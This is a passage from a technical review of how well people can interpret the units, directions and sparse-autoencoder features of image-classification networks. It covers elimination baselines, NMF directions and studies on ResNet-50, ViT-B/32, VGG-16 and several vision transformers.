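| Stage of training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Before training | Above chance |
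| After one epoch | About 0.93 |
| Remaining epochs | Gradual decline |

The untrained network's units seemed to depend heavily on color, which is enough to make some of them predictable. During the first epoch, the score rose most in the later layers and did not improve in the early ones. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that the network first learns simple features, such as colors and basic shapes, because these quickly improve its accuracy, and then replaces them with more complex features that people find harder to recognize.

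They present this as a hypothesis, supported by examples of units whose scores fell during training. If it is right, late layers are easiest to predict while they detect colors and simple shapes, and become harder to predict as their features become more like those expected from the hierarchy. A high score in a late layer would then not be evidence that its units detect objects.

### Answering by elimination

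Some of Borowski and colleagues' participants had answered by elimination, using the low-activation references to rule out one of the query images. If those references all show corn, for example, and so does one query image, a participant can easily choose the other.

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin and colleagues measured how much elimination matters. They took trials from the nine-model study, kept the low-activation references, and replaced the high-activation ones with photographs from the middle of each unit's range, ranked 25,000th out of 50,000. These photographs contain little or no information about what activates the unit. If people needed to understand what activates a unit to answer correctly, they should have scored 50%.

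They scored higher than that for both networks. For ResNet-50, 62 participants chose correctly in 60.0% of trials (95% confidence interval 58.1% to 62.0%), and for ViT-B/32, 46 participants did so in 53.6% (51.3% to 55.9%). Colin and colleagues then subtracted these baselines from the published scores of 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. ResNet-50 is 23 points above its baseline and ViT-B/32 is about 26 points above (27 in their paper), so ViT-B/32 ranks higher after the subtraction.

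The automated score has the same weakness. In the example with the heron and the truck, suppose the high-activation references instead resemble both photographs equally, with a similarity of 0.30. Then Δ is 0.10 for the heron and −0.05 for the truck, and the probability of a correct choice is still σ(0.15/0.16), or 72%. All of the advantage over guessing comes from the low-activation references. GoogLeNet's first place among the 835 networks could therefore be partly due to units whose questions are easy to answer by elimination, although nobody has run the control on GoogLeNet.

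### Whether to subtract the baseline

Comparing people's accuracy with and without an explanation is standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability of a correct prediction with it minus the probability without it. But the participants in Colin and colleagues' control still had part of an explanation, the nine low-activation references, which are half of what the original participants saw. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments on GoogLeNet, people who saw no references scored close to 50%. If people would also score close to 50% without references on ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, subtracting that baseline would leave the published order unchanged.

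The appropriate baseline depends on the question. Knowing what suppresses a unit helps predict its activations, so there is no reason to correct for that knowledge if prediction is the only goal. A correction makes sense when the goal is to learn what the unit detects, because someone can succeed by elimination without knowing this.

Even then, simple subtraction is flawed because a network with a higher baseline has less room for improvement. Participants could gain at most 40 points over ResNet-50's baseline, but 46.4 points over ViT-B/32's. The two ways of answering also overlap, since people could have answered some trials by either elimination or recognition.

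If elimination and recognition work independently and participants guess whenever both fail, ResNet-50's baseline of 60% means that participants can eliminate the wrong answer in 20% of trials and guess correctly in half of the other 80%. To reach 83% overall, they must then recognize the right answer in 57.5% of the trials where elimination fails. The same calculation gives 56.9% for ViT-B/32.

| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
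|---|---|---|
| Published score | 83% | 80% |
| Score with uninformative references | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Gain over the baseline | 23 points | 26.4 points |
| Gain as a share of the possible gain | 57.5% | 56.9% |

ResNet-50 is ahead by the raw scores, behind after subtraction and practically level by the last measure. The assumption of independence may be wrong, and the baselines may not reflect what people do in the normal task. Participants who can't find a pattern in the high-activation references probably pay more attention to the others, which would make the baseline too high. But they might also be misled by an irrelevant pattern in the uninformative photographs, which would make it too low.

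The differences are also too small, compared with the uncertainty, to establish that either network is easier to understand. In the pilot for the nine-model study, scores varied between units with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 84 units, that gives each network's average a margin of error of about three points, before adding the uncertainty in the baselines.

The control is therefore stronger evidence that networks shouldn't be ranked by small differences than that the reversed ranking is correct. The finding that people get useful information from natural exemplars still holds, because both networks remain far above their baselines. But the control suggests that the 80% figure overstates how often people recognize what activates a unit.

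### Directions instead of single units

All of these scores evaluate single units, but a network may instead store its features as directions in activation space. Bau and colleagues had compared single units only with random directions, which are a weaker alternative than directions learned from the activations. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that for AlexNet, the principal components of a layer's activations (the directions in which they vary most) describe the network more completely than single units do and are easier for people to interpret.

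In the earlier example of superposition, one unit responds to dogs and cars and another to birds and cars. A dog therefore gives the activations (1, 0), a bird (0, 1) and a car (1, 1). A method that looks for recurring patterns in these pairs could list three directions, one for each object, even though the layer has only two units.

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, compared units with directions of this kind in three experiments with 481 people. They used ResNet-50 and VGG-16, which the nine-model study had left out, and sampled 80 units from each. For every unit, they found a matching direction as follows:

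1. Collect the 300 photographs that activate the unit most.
2. Record the activations of the unit's whole layer for these photographs.
3. Find ten directions that can be added together, in different amounts, to approximate those activations. Neither the directions nor the amounts may contain negative numbers. (This is non-negative matrix factorization.)
4. Keep the direction that is most often the strongest of the ten.

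Participants then did a version of the forced-choice task with natural exemplars for either the units or the directions. The task was consistently easier with directions, and their advantage increased in deeper layers. This is consistent with some GoogLeNet units, such as 4e:55, being polysemantic.

Colin and colleagues also measured how closely each direction follows a single unit. For a direction *d* in a layer of *p* units, the measure is

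*H*(*d*) = (√*p* − ‖*d*‖₁/‖*d*‖₂) / (√*p* − 1)

where ‖*d*‖₁ is the sum of the direction's entries and ‖*d*‖₂ is its length. In a layer of four units, the direction (1, 0, 0, 0) is a single unit and has a value of 1. The direction (1, 1, 0, 0) has a value of 0.59, and (1, 1, 1, 1), which uses all four equally, has a value of 0.

By this measure, ResNet-50's directions are spread over more units than VGG-16's, so studying one unit at a time would obscure its features more. Consistent with this, ResNet-50 was easier to understand than VGG-16 only when participants saw directions. The choice of units or directions can therefore change which architecture looks more interpretable. The nine-model study used only units, as did Network Dissection's main counts.

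In this comparison, each direction represents only one of the ten patterns the method found in the photographs that activate a unit most strongly, so it is bound to be more coherent than the unit. Participants never saw the other nine patterns, which may also matter to the network. Colin and colleagues define interpretability as how reliably people recognize a common visual pattern and find it in new images. A direction can be interpretable by this definition whether its pattern is a texture or an object, so the growing advantage of directions in deep layers doesn't show that they correspond to objects. The advantage does mean that experiments on single units probably underestimate how understandable deep layers are.

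### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to represent a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a much longer list. Researchers experimented with sparse combinations of this kind before applying them to neural networks. According to *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), those earlier experiments produced filters like those of simple cells in the visual cortex.

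In *SALVE* (2025), Vegard Flovik trained a sparse autoencoder on the final pooling layer of a ResNet-18 and used activation maximization on the resulting directions. For one direction, the image began as noise, developed round shapes and eventually resembled golf balls. Flovik also edited the network's final weights to suppress a direction linked to churches, which reduced accuracy on churches almost to zero and barely affected other categories. This is good evidence that the direction matters to the network's answers, but it doesn't show whether the direction depends on the shape of a church or on textures and parts that churches share. Flovik did not test whether the synthesized images help people predict anything.

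The evidence that sparse autoencoders make networks easier to understand is mixed. Zimmermann and colleagues compared a layer's original units with the directions from two kinds of sparse autoencoder and found no systematic difference in their automated interpretability score. They describe this as a first exploratory analysis. The experiments on ResNet-50 and VGG-16 found directions by a different method and used human participants instead of an automated score, so the two results don't directly contradict each other.

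In their 2026 study, Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoders and replaced the forced-choice task with two tasks that people can't solve by elimination. For each feature, participants saw a MACO image, nine natural exemplars and heatmaps. In the first task, they clicked on the part of a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active. A click on a location with average activation scored 50. In the second task, they described the feature in their own words.

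In a test of six networks with 377 people, the scores for clicking ranged from 71 for DINOv2, which learned from unlabeled images, to 86 for a ViT-B trained on labeled ones. The four networks with more general training, including CLIP, all scored below that ViT-B. Features were easier to understand in networks where each feature was active in a small part of the image.

All six networks are vision transformers, however, so the study adds nothing directly to the comparison of AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. Because Colin and colleagues studied only one late layer in each network, their results can't show how features change with depth. They also can't show whether the synthesized image helped, since everyone saw it together with photographs and heatmaps.

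A further problem with using sparse autoencoders to catalog features is that training them from a different random start can produce different features. Colin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder for each network and found a reasonably close match for between 50% and 84% of the features, depending on the network. Restricting the analysis to those features changed the average scores very little, so the comparison between networks seems fairly stable. But a picture of a single feature may show something that another run would not find. This problem doesn't arise for the channels of a trained ResNet-50, because everyone who downloads the network gets the same ones.
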